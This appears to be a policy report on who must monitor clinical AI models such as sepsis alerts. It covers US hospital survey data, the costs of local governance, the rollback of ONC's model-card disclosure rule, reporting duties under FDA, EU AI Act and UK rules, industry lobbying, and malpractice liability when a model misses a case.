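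System hospitals' advantage may come partly from the wording of the question, which asked about testing on data "from your hospital or health system". A 25-bed hospital could truthfully answer yes if analysts had tested the model only on patients at the system's main hospital, 100 miles away. For-profit hospitals' figures are suspiciously uniform, at 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% for monitoring, as one would expect if a few large chains each gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

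Independent hospitals monitor least, but they also use fewer models. The table's figures imply that about 23% of independent hospitals use predictive AI but do not report monitoring most of it, compared with 33% of system hospitals. A policy aimed only at small independent hospitals would therefore miss most of the hospitals with this problem.

The survey probably overstates how well hospitals monitor their clinical AI. Only 51% of hospitals responded, though the analysis weights the answers to correct for this, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, describing their own organisation. "Evaluation or monitoring" after launch could mean a single check in the second month. The questions also cover billing and scheduling models, so a hospital might track its predictions of missed appointments more carefully than its sepsis alert.

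Of the respondents, 15% didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias, and 18% didn't know whether it monitored them. Apparently only about 3% said their hospital had tested none of its models for accuracy. If the person chosen as best informed about a hospital's technology cannot say whether anyone monitors its models, it is hard to believe that anyone there is really answerable for them.

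Only 3% of users named nobody as accountable for evaluating models, and 66% had a committee or task force to do it. But 74% named more than one accountable party, and 38% named four or five. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. Having several accountable parties could equally mean that each expects another to act. The survey had no question about who could switch a model off.

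These testing figures do not cover generative AI. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used it in the health record and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Both sets of figures are more than two years old. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

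### Twelve studies that report no continuing oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live.

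The finding doesn't support that conclusion. Researchers may not mention oversight because the hospital has none, but they may also have left it out or finished writing before it began. They tend to write up a deployment soon after launch, when there is little monitoring to describe. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

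Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if the sample were random, the studies reported everything, and 22% of all deployments had such a mechanism, a sample of 12 would include none about 5% of the time. At least one place, Stanford, does have continuing oversight, with monitoring plans that specify who must act when a result changes.

The review and the federal survey could both be right, because they cover different things. A data scientist's quarterly check of a model's accuracy counts as monitoring in the survey, even if no nurse or physician sees the result. The review's finding probably means that researchers seldom describe clinicians' role after launch, which makes it hard for other hospitals to copy a good arrangement.

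### What local governance costs

Hospitals have very little data for judging whether they have the staff and money for this work. Shah and colleagues, whose evaluation of the note-writing tool Hyperscribe took 919 hours of clinicians' time, cite a review of 35 governance frameworks for AI in health care and say that the theory has few working examples with operational data. They also cite a trial plan for monitoring AI note-writers across 8,527 consultations, which measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were correct. The federal survey didn't ask how many hours a committee spends on each model or how many models it oversees.

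Each existing figure comes from a single project. The 919 hours are roughly half of one person's working year and don't include engineers' time. Duke's 2017 estimate for validating a kidney model and fitting it into local workflow was $90,000.

A cost of that kind is much higher per encounter at a small hospital. If a $90,000 test covered the 198,494 encounters in Mass General Brigham's sepsis study, it would cost 45 cents per encounter. Each of that system's two smallest hospitals had around 5,500 encounters in the same period, so the same test at one of them would cost about $16 per encounter. Duke's figure is old, and a simpler test would be cheaper, but the small hospital would still pay about 36 times as much per encounter for any test whose cost is the same however many patients there are.

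Staff time is a similar problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model needs 40 hours of review before launch and three hours of monitoring a month afterwards. A health system with 30 models that adds ten a year would need 1,480 hours annually, which is most of a full-time job, and it could hire someone with the right skills. A hospital with three models would need only 108 hours a year. Nobody can recruit a data scientist for two hours a week, so the work falls to a nurse or an IT manager who has never done it.

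Money does not guarantee good governance either. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study that found three approaches among these relatively rich institutions. Some had explicit, thorough procedures for reviewing models. Others were adapting their existing procedures for health-record software. At the rest, one person decided whether to use a model, without consistent requirements for evaluating it. The study also found that health-record vendors strongly influenced how the centres governed AI.

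### A large system's process and a small hospital's

Duke's process of setting targets, running the model in the background and studying it prospectively needs clinical leaders, analysts, researchers, and engineers who can connect a model to live records. Other large organisations involve even more people. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a UK National Health Service trust drew up a checklist for introducing AI, based mainly on its experience with software that detects fractures. Staff studied cases where clinicians and the software disagreed, and improved the process by planning, trying and reviewing changes in short cycles. They then turned recurring problems, in areas such as staffing, procurement and monitoring, into checklist items.

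A dozen groups, including radiology, nursing informatics, clinical safety and data science, helped write the checklist. The trust has since used it on other imaging projects, but has not independently tested whether it prevents harm. A small hospital could copy the checklist at almost no cost, but it would lack staff in most of the roles that helped write it.

A critical access hospital is remote and has about 25 beds at most. It cannot run Duke's process on a smaller scale, because its patients would yield too few cases and it has nobody to do the analysis. It could do something more modest:

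- Use few models, and only those with published results from several hospitals, including some that resemble it.
- Run each one silently for a few weeks to find out whether the data feed works and how many alerts the nurses would get.
- Give one clinician the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee.
- Record the software version, the number of alerts and the share that staff answered each month.
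- Read the chart of every patient who had the condition.

The last step is feasible at small hospitals because they have so few cases. Under the broadest definition of sepsis, Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had about nine cases a month each. At 15 minutes per chart, each hospital could review a month's cases in a little over two hours. Reviewers would need a long time to detect a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, but they would see individual failures and often the reason for them, such as a blood result that arrived late or an alert that nobody opened. A large hospital with hundreds of cases can usually review only a sample.

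The hospital's parent system, the manufacturer or a shared service would still have to provide the statistical testing. If none of them does, the hospital relies on the vendor's account of the model.

### The disclosure rule and its withdrawal

Federal rules briefly specified what that account had to contain. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's data-exchange programmes. In late 2023 ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified products to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offered.

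The requirement took effect in January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The disclosures covered who developed and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label.

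A card like this might have helped hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model. If it had listed the inputs and explained how Epic defined sepsis, someone might have asked whether the model was predicting the disease or only detecting that a doctor had begun to treat it. But disclosure helps much less at a hospital where no one understands why an antibiotic order is a suspicious input.

ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. On 26 October 2026 it finalised HTI-5, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The proposal would have removed 34, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls the final version significantly scaled back. The final rule still cuts the AI disclosures. Developers must comply with the 31 attributes and the risk-management requirement until both end on 28 December 2026. The text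 of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), delays a few other provisions until 1 January 2027.

ONC expects less paperwork to give developers more time for hospitals' specific needs, and easier certification to bring more competitors into the market. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for removing the model card requirement: clinicians rarely opened the cards during patient care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it made the proposal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's AI deregulation policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

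The cost argument is hard to assess because the published estimates cover the whole rule. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would have saved $1.53 billion. The final rule will save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The estimate rose slightly even though the number of abolished criteria fell from 34 to 14, so it can't be used to work out what the model cards cost. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the proposal as a whole would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each.

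Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software, rather than clinicians at the bedside. The certification text is consistent with this account. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires the software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision-support tools, and those users have the most reason to read a card.

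The reported finding that clinicians rarely opened the cards is weak evidence that the cards were useless. If a hospital's committee read the cards for its 20 tools once a year, that would be 20 openings, while clinicians may see tens of thousands of alerts. Usage would look negligible even if every purchase had depended on a card. A record of tools that hospitals rejected, or set up differently, because of what a card disclosed would be better evidence of whether the cards are useful.

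The surveys cannot show whether the disclosures helped, because the 2024 round closed before they became compulsory. Among hospitals that used models, the share that tested most or all of them for accuracy had already risen from 63% to 71% by then, although some hospitals may have been preparing for the requirement. The critics give a plausible account of how the disclosures would help, but have no measurements showing that they did.

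ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety holds for software the FDA reviews, such as the Bayesian Health sepsis flag, which has a public summary and labelling, however thin. The argument fails for non-device software, which the FDA does not regulate, partly because it assumes a professional can review the basis for the software's recommendations. The model cards gave professionals some of the information they need for that review. With neither agency overseeing such software, the federal government will not require developers to tell hospitals how it was tested.

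Nonalgorithmic says that no federal rule now requires developers to monitor a predictive tool after launch. This is slightly overstated, because the FDA's conditions for sepsis software still do. The statement seems right for tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require a new set with every update. Developers that have already produced the cards could continue to supply them cheaply, and HTI-5 does not stop them. But in 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the vendor of their electronic health record system, which a hospital cannot easily replace over a missing document. A system with 50 hospitals may get the clause it wants, while an independent hospital will probably have to accept the standard contract.

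### What money can and cannot fix

Limited capacity is not the only obstacle to monitoring, since 35% of hospitals with 400 beds or more that use models did not report monitoring most of them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports several reasons Nong and colleagues suggest hospitals might skip thorough evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical capacity, the absence of financial incentives, underestimating the possible harm and believing that nobody requires the work. A clear legal duty would address the last of these reasons at hospitals that can already afford to comply.

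Funding would help the other hospitals, especially if it paid for staff that several of them could share. Testing is more common at hospitals in systems than at independent ones, which suggests that sharing staff can help. But hospitals in systems also have more money, and their survey results include tests done elsewhere.

Even with generous funding, a 25-bed hospital would not see 500 sepsis cases in a year, and it could not get a vendor's validation data if the vendor refused to share them. Local accountability therefore cannot work if it requires every hospital to prove that each of its models is accurate, because small hospitals could not do so.

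A narrower version of hospital accountability could still be feasible. Each hospital would have to know which models it runs, check their data feeds and alerts, review failures, send its data to whoever can analyse them, and be able to stop a model. This might take a small hospital with a few models half a day a month. Larger hospitals could reasonably be required to do more.

Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, and without funding, some of those might switch it off rather than take on another duty, even a modest one. Patients would lose nothing if the model was useless, but if it was a sepsis alert that saved lives, some would die as a result. Where the evidence of benefit is strong, paying for half a day a month is clearly better than losing the tool. A hospital that cannot spare the time should not turn on a model whose evidence of benefit is weak.

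## Who must monitor and report under US, EU and UK law

US federal law does not specifically require a hospital to check whether a clinical AI model is still accurate. In the United States, the EU and the UK, most duties after sale fall on the manufacturer, and many apply only if the software counts as a medical device. Of the three, the EU plans to give hospitals the most extensive duties, starting in August 2028.

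| Duty | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; hospital too from August 2028 | Manufacturer; NHS organisations in England must manage clinical risks |
| Report harm | Manufacturer; hospital for deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturer; hospital too from August 2028, and already in some countries | Manufacturer; doctors under professional rules |
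| Inform users | Manufacturer, when it corrects or recalls a device | Manufacturer, through safety notices | Manufacturer, through safety notices |
| Suspend use | No specific duty on hospitals, but the FDA can order a stop | Hospital, from August 2028, if it suspects a risk | No specific duty on hospitals, but the regulator can restrict a device |
| Keep logs of the model's operation | No specific duty | Manufacturer and hospital, from August 2028, for at least six months | No specific duty |
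| Main enforcer | FDA | National authorities | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |

The last column leaves out Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law.

### Reporting to the FDA

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2026, requires device manufacturers to follow the international standard ISO 13485. In comments quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists what companies must do after sale: gather feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that do not meet requirements, and make improvements. Because the same rules cover infusion pumps and software, they do not specify how often the maker of a sepsis model must recalculate its sensitivity. The FDA's special conditions for sepsis software partly fill this gap by requiring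 continued measurement.

Manufacturers must also report harm. A company has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. If the event requires urgent action to protect the public, the company has five working days.

Hospitals have a narrower duty. Within ten working days, a hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. It does not have to report malfunctions, so if a data feed fails and the sepsis flags stop but no patient is harmed, this regulation does not require the hospital to report it. Doctors' offices are exempt, and individual clinicians can report but do not have to.

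A manufacturer that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health must notify the FDA within ten working days. If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. No federal rule requires a hospital to switch off a model when its own staff suspect a fault. Medicare requires hospitals to run a quality programme that tracks adverse events. The requirement does not mention AI tools, though a careful hospital would include them in the programme.

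FDA reporting requirements do not apply to non-device software. If a non-device risk score fails to flag a patient who then dies, neither the developer nor the hospital has to tell the FDA.

### What the adverse-event database misses

Reports from manufacturers and hospitals go into MAUDE, a public FDA database. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched it for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They found only 943 reports for 823 devices. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, so most of the devices had none. Some of those devices may be safe, but Babic and colleagues conclude that the database is not good enough to show whether they are.

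The reporting form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Babic and colleagues describe three problems that do not fit these categories well. A device may be used on patients who differ from those in its training data, the relation between inputs and outcomes may change, or the model may give very different results for similar patients.

The legal definition of a malfunction adds to the difficulty, because it covers any failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A sepsis flag with a stated sensitivity of 80% misses one case in five when it works normally, so a single missed case is not evidence of a malfunction. If its sensitivity falls to 70%, the flag no longer performs as labelled, but staff cannot detect the drop from any single patient.

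Counting reports does not solve the problem either. Suppose hospitals use a sepsis flag in a million encounters a year, 3% of those encounters involve sepsis, and staff report 1% of the missed cases to the FDA. At a sensitivity of 80%, the flag misses 6,000 cases and the FDA receives 60 reports. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the FDA receives 90. If sensitivity stays at 80% but use of the flag doubles, it receives 120. Unless the agency knows how many patients the flag covered, it could mistake wider use for a larger decline in safety than an actual drop in sensitivity.

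The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA to add fields to the reporting form for algorithmic stability and for differences between the training data and the patients served. These fields would make reports more useful, but only if someone measures drift first. A hospital that has never calculated its model's sensitivity would leave them blank.

### Discrimination rules and state laws

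One federal rule gives hospitals duties that also cover non-device software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. These duties have applied since May 2025, and the health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces them. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but not these duties.

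The health department cited this rule when it withdrew the model cards, but the rule does not cover accuracy in general. A model that missed half of all sepsis cases in every group could comply with it. The rule matters for results like the one at Tufts, where Epic's model caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases in young patients than in old ones. If the model uses age as an input, a hospital with such a gap should at least consider whether a different threshold would reduce it. But the hospital first has to know what the inputs are. It can learn from the model cards whether a tool uses characteristics such as race and sex, but developers can soon stop supplying those cards.

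State laws on clinical AI often concern disclosure to patients. Since January 2025, California has required hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health and how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has reviewed are exempt. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Neither law requires hospitals to measure how well their tools perform.

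### The EU's duties for manufacturers and hospitals

EU device law comes closer to treating drift as a reportable event, because its definition of an incident includes deterioration in a device's performance. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must run a surveillance system for each device and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could make the device's risks unacceptable. A manufacturer whose sepsis flag began to miss more cases might have to report the trend even if no single case was reportable, but the manufacturer would need outcome data from hospitals to notice it.

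The regulation directs member states to encourage hospitals, clinicians and patients to report, but does not itself require hospitals to do so. Some countries go further; Germany, for example, requires professional users of devices to report suspected serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act will give hospitals direct duties for high-risk systems. These include AI devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, which covers most diagnostic software. The hospital, as deployer, will have to:

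- use the system according to its instructions and assign competent, trained people to oversee it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant findings to the provider, usually the manufacturer
- suspend use, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk
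- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them

This is close to site-level accountability. Its one large weakness is that the manufacturer writes the instructions that the monitoring follows, so a hospital given vague instructions could comply while checking very little. Six months of logs is much more than the FAMOS trial kept, but it could still be too short to investigate a cancer that software missed on an X-ray a year earlier.

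The duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list of high-risk uses, and the duties apply to them from 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of these requirements do not apply directly. If that reform becomes law in time, the duties may never take effect for most hospital AI.

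**A hospital can become a provider by changing a model.** Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Retraining a model on local patients' data, as four US health systems did with Epic's, might count as a substantial modification unless the original provider had planned for it. A European hospital that tried to improve a poor model could therefore take on far more legal work than one that left it alone. Device law, however, exempts hospitals that build devices for their own patients from most requirements if they meet certain conditions, including reviewing experience from clinical use and correcting faults.

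A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so many public hospitals may face no financial penalty.

### Great Britain's surveillance rules

New postmarket surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan for each device, look for trends, and report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner after a death. The rules closely resemble the EU's, and they too apply to manufacturers rather than hospitals. Hospital staff can report problems to the MHRA through its voluntary Yellow Card scheme.

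Doctors have less choice, because the General Medical Council's professional standards require them to report device incidents that put patients at risk. The UK has perhaps the clearest reporting duty for individual clinicians of the three jurisdictions. But doctors can report only what they notice, and it is hard to notice when a device fails to flag sepsis.

England also has a safety standard, DCB0160, for NHS organisations that deploy health software. The organisation must appoint a senior clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log and a written safety case. This gives the hospital a named person who answers for safety. The standard applies even to software that is not a medical device. It sets no schedule for measuring a model's accuracy, so a hospital could list drift as a hazard and never check for it.

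In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence included a question about how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

### Why hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible

US organisations have argued over the same question in two FDA consultations. In autumn 2025 the agency asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

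In its letter of 1 December 2025, AHA wrote that AI companies "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It argued that many AI systems are black boxes, which makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws. It asked for standards for what vendors should measure, when a result requires further evaluation, and what vendors should tell users about continuing performance.

The AHA represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, which would save money if vendors did this work. The argument is still sound when the fault is inside the model, because usually only the manufacturer can inspect or repair it. It is weaker for detecting problems, because a hospital can count the sepsis patients a flag missed without knowing how the model works.

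AHA also told the FDA that hospitals "continually assess the strengths and limitations of AI models they use", but in its own 2024 survey, only 58% of hospitals with predictive AI reported monitoring most or all of their models. The survey does support AHA's point that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for governance. AHA asked several federal departments to work together on training, technical help and possible grants. Its members would benefit from grants, but small hospitals could not do much more monitoring without them.

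**AHA would exempt the software with the least oversight.** It wrote that clinical decision support tools "should not be subject to evaluation and monitoring standards", because Congress excluded certain tools of this kind from the definition of a device. This is largely right about the FDA's powers. AHA also argued that some tools are built for a particular problem and may be in use for only about six months. That justifies a short monitoring plan but not an exemption, because a patient in the second month faces the same risk however long the tool stays in use. Hospitals often build such tools themselves, so the exemption would spare them duties that they want the FDA to place on companies.

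In the letter, AHA also suggested that companies could submit detailed monitoring plans and get more uses cleared under fewer premarket 510(k) applications. It noted that companies often pass application fees on to hospitals through higher prices. The idea resembles the Harrison.ai petition that the FDA refused four months later, although AHA would keep some review and add special controls. Hospitals would get new functions sooner and perhaps more cheaply, but their patients would depend more heavily on the manufacturer's monitoring.

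On 19 October 2026, the AHA sent the FDA further recommendations, which covered generative devices (AHA, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that other provider groups took a position similar to that in the AHA's earlier letter, arguing that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telemedicine lobby group also called for manufacturer accountability, along with predetermined change control plans and federal-state "sandboxes", which are usually supervised trials under relaxed rules.

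Manufacturers are best equipped to find a fault that affects every customer, if they can pool data from many hospitals. But they have no such advantage with a fault at a single site. They may also lose sales if they publish bad results, so a duty on them to look for faults would need an enforcer who can inspect their data.

The American Medical Association wants physicians to be "full partners at every stage of the AI lifecycle", including surveillance after sale. It describes clinical experts as "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for a given use. In a 2026 press release on regulating generative AI, it calls for risk-based oversight. Physicians have knowledge that developers lack, and the association has an obvious interest in giving them influence. But partners normally share the work, which here includes monitoring. If only clinicians can judge whether a note or a diagnosis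 is right, manufacturers cannot monitor these tools without them, and someone has to pay for their time. Hospitals are better suited to that duty than individual doctors, who see too few cases to notice a gradual decline.

### Why device makers say that existing controls are enough

In the 2025 consultation, AdvaMed, the largest lobby group for device makers, opposed new rules. It wrote, in comments quoted by RAPS, that "the appropriate answer is not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". It wanted the FDA to rely on companies' existing quality systems. MDMA agreed, as did the endoscope maker Olympus, which said manufacturers "already collect and assess real-world data, including device logs and complaint information".

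These companies would pay for any new requirement, but they are right that the duties exist and that the FDA can enforce them. A second set of rules could also make a company report the same fault twice in different formats. But much of the current system starts with a complaint. A surgeon notices when a tool breaks, whereas a sepsis model that misses slightly more patients each month may prompt no complaint. Device logs record how many flags the model raised, but not which unflagged patients had sepsis.

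Some evidence also suggests that companies do not always use these controls well. RAPS notes that complaint handling and feedback are among the most frequent problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the new quality regulation. Those records cover all kinds of devices, so AI companies may do better or worse than average. The review cited by Dolin and colleagues is more direct evidence, because only 9% of the tools it covered had a surveillance plan. That share should have been far higher if existing rules were enough in practice.

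AdvaMed had taken the same position on generative AI before the 2025 consultation. It considered the FDA's powers before and after a device is sold sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025). Radiologists have their own interest in the matter, since loosely regulated software could compete with them. AdvaMed (2026) repeated its case in a February letter to the health department, citing its members' 25 years of experience with AI devices. According to AdvaMed's summary of the letter, it also wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI devices. A single regulator would be simpler for companies, but hospitals would have no other federal regulator to turn to if the FDA chose not to enforce a rule.

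By contrast, CTA, the trade group for consumer technology companies, told the FDA that there are "few established protocols" for deciding who should monitor generative tools after launch, and how. It still opposed burdensome mandates and preferred partnerships between government, developers and healthcare organisations. Its members would gain from voluntary arrangements, so its admission that few protocols exist is more credible than its proposed solution.

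### Proposals to share the work

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) favoured duties at several levels. It asked for continuous monitoring, version control, and triggers for retesting or correcting a model. For models that change, it suggested a system like the one that tracks drug side effects. It also wanted hospitals to pool their data and publish combined results, including how performance changes after updates. It wrote that committees of informaticians, clinicians and technical experts within each hospital "play a critical role in oversight and accountability".

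AMIA's members are informaticians, so its proposal would create work for them. They also know how to do that work, and pooled data would address a problem that neither a small hospital nor a complaints system can solve. The letter's main weakness is that it rarely specifies who must do what. It leaves out who would pay for the committees and what a hospital without an informatician should do.

When the FDA's advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024, they were divided on whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, RAPS reports. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, said that "local governance is probably the most important thing", because values are often local. Local values are a good reason for a hospital to choose its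 own alert threshold, but they do not affect whether a model has become less accurate.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) represents device makers, developers of language models and healthcare systems, so its members are on both sides of this dispute. In its letter of 19 October 2026, it asked the FDA to match evidence and postmarket controls to a device's risk, without abrupt steps between categories. It warned that companies may otherwise "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". This is a fair point, because if software that gives advice needs little monitoring and software that acts needs a great deal, a company has a reason to add a button for a clinician to click so that its software counts as giving advice.

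The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. That is reasonable if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. Otherwise, the company gets lighter requirements by relying on a safety check that the clinician cannot perform. In comments quoted by RAPS, the Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, likewise told the FDA that human involvement can reduce risk. It would still allow mandatory postmarket studies for high-risk devices, which goes further than relying on complaints.

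Even if the FDA made monitoring the manufacturers' responsibility, as hospitals ask, manufacturers would need to know which patients had the condition. That information is in hospital records, and US law has no general requirement for hospitals to send it to them. The AHA asked the FDA to minimise the burden on end users, while the device makers pointed to the data they already collect. Under a rule that satisfied both, a company could count its sepsis flags without knowing how many cases they missed. The gap would be smaller if hospitals had to send basic outcome data to the manufacturer or a shared registry, with funding for those that could not otherwise afford it.

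## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Suppose the vendor of a hospital's sepsis model retrains it and installs the new version on the vendor's own servers. Nobody at the hospital tests it. A week later, a patient develops sepsis and the model does not flag it. Her treatment starts nine hours late, and she loses a leg.

In the United States, an injured patient could sue the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer, mostly under state law. To win a negligence claim against any of them, the patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Each point must be more likely true than not.

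### The few cases so far

No US court appears to have decided a case about a clinical model that got worse after an update. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports little case law on AI injuries and no clear framework for claims against developers. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 relevant decisions, but these covered ordinary software as well as AI, and some had nothing to do with health care. Four cases are useful here:

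| Case | Alleged fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lowe v. Cerner* | A confusing screen made physicians think they had scheduled medication | The court allowed the claim of a defective interface |
| *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital* | A hospital did not update the software on a surgical microscope | Patients could sue for ordinary negligence |
| *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) | Heart-screening software classed a young adult as "normal", and he died weeks later | The claim against the physicians could go to trial, but the court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer |
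| *Winters v. OpenAI* (filed July 2026) | ChatGPT's advice allegedly delayed emergency treatment for a blood clot in the lung | Pending |

The plaintiff in the last case is a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the court has joined his suit with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. No hospital chose or supervised the chatbot, so the case is unlikely to settle how a vendor and a hospital should divide liability.

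### The claim against the physician

A physician must provide the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would provide. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, work through eight combinations of what an AI recommends, whether it is right and whether the physician follows it. They conclude that the AI's advice currently makes little difference to liability. A physician who gives the standard treatment is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something better. A physician who injures a patient with a non-standard treatment is probably liable, even if the AI recommended it.

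The strength of the patient's claim therefore depends on whether a competent physician would have recognised sepsis from her symptoms and blood results. The missing flag is not in itself a defence, especially if the labelling forbids basing a diagnosis on the flag alone, as Bayesian Health's does. The claim in *Sampson* was similarly that the physicians should have questioned the software's reassuring result. If the hospital never told her that it used AI, she might also claim that she had not given informed consent, a possibility Stanford HAI raises.

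The standard could change if most physicians come to rely on such flags. Price, Gerke and Cohen expect this to happen faster in some specialties than in others. Courts would probably still protect physicians who kept using older methods, because malpractice law generally accepts the practice of a respectable minority.

Jurors may already be willing to excuse a physician who follows an AI's non-standard advice. In a study of 2,000 people that the chapter describes, most thought the physician should not be liable, even when the advice injured the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock trials in which a radiologist missed something that the AI had flagged. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time over a missed brain bleed and 78.7% over a missed lung cancer, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer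 jurors ruled against the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate.

These results suggest that a jury would be more forgiving of the physician in the sepsis case, since the model was wrong too. They also give physicians a reason to want local monitoring, because a measured false alarm rate helps justify overruling a flag. But mock jurors do not hear days of expert testimony, and most real cases never reach a jury.

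### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses. Many physicians are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the physician as its own and that the patient relied on this. The hospital is not liable on either basis if everyone who treated the patient acted reasonably.

The patient could instead argue that the hospital itself was careless to adopt the model or keep using it. Hospitals must check physicians' competence before they join the staff and again afterwards, typically every two years. Price, Gerke and Cohen think a patient could argue for a similar duty to check AI, although courts may not want to treat software like a member of staff. They doubt that courts would make hospitals supervise each recommendation as it appears. Even if a court accepted the comparison with physicians,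 a check every two years would probably miss a bad update that was only a week old.

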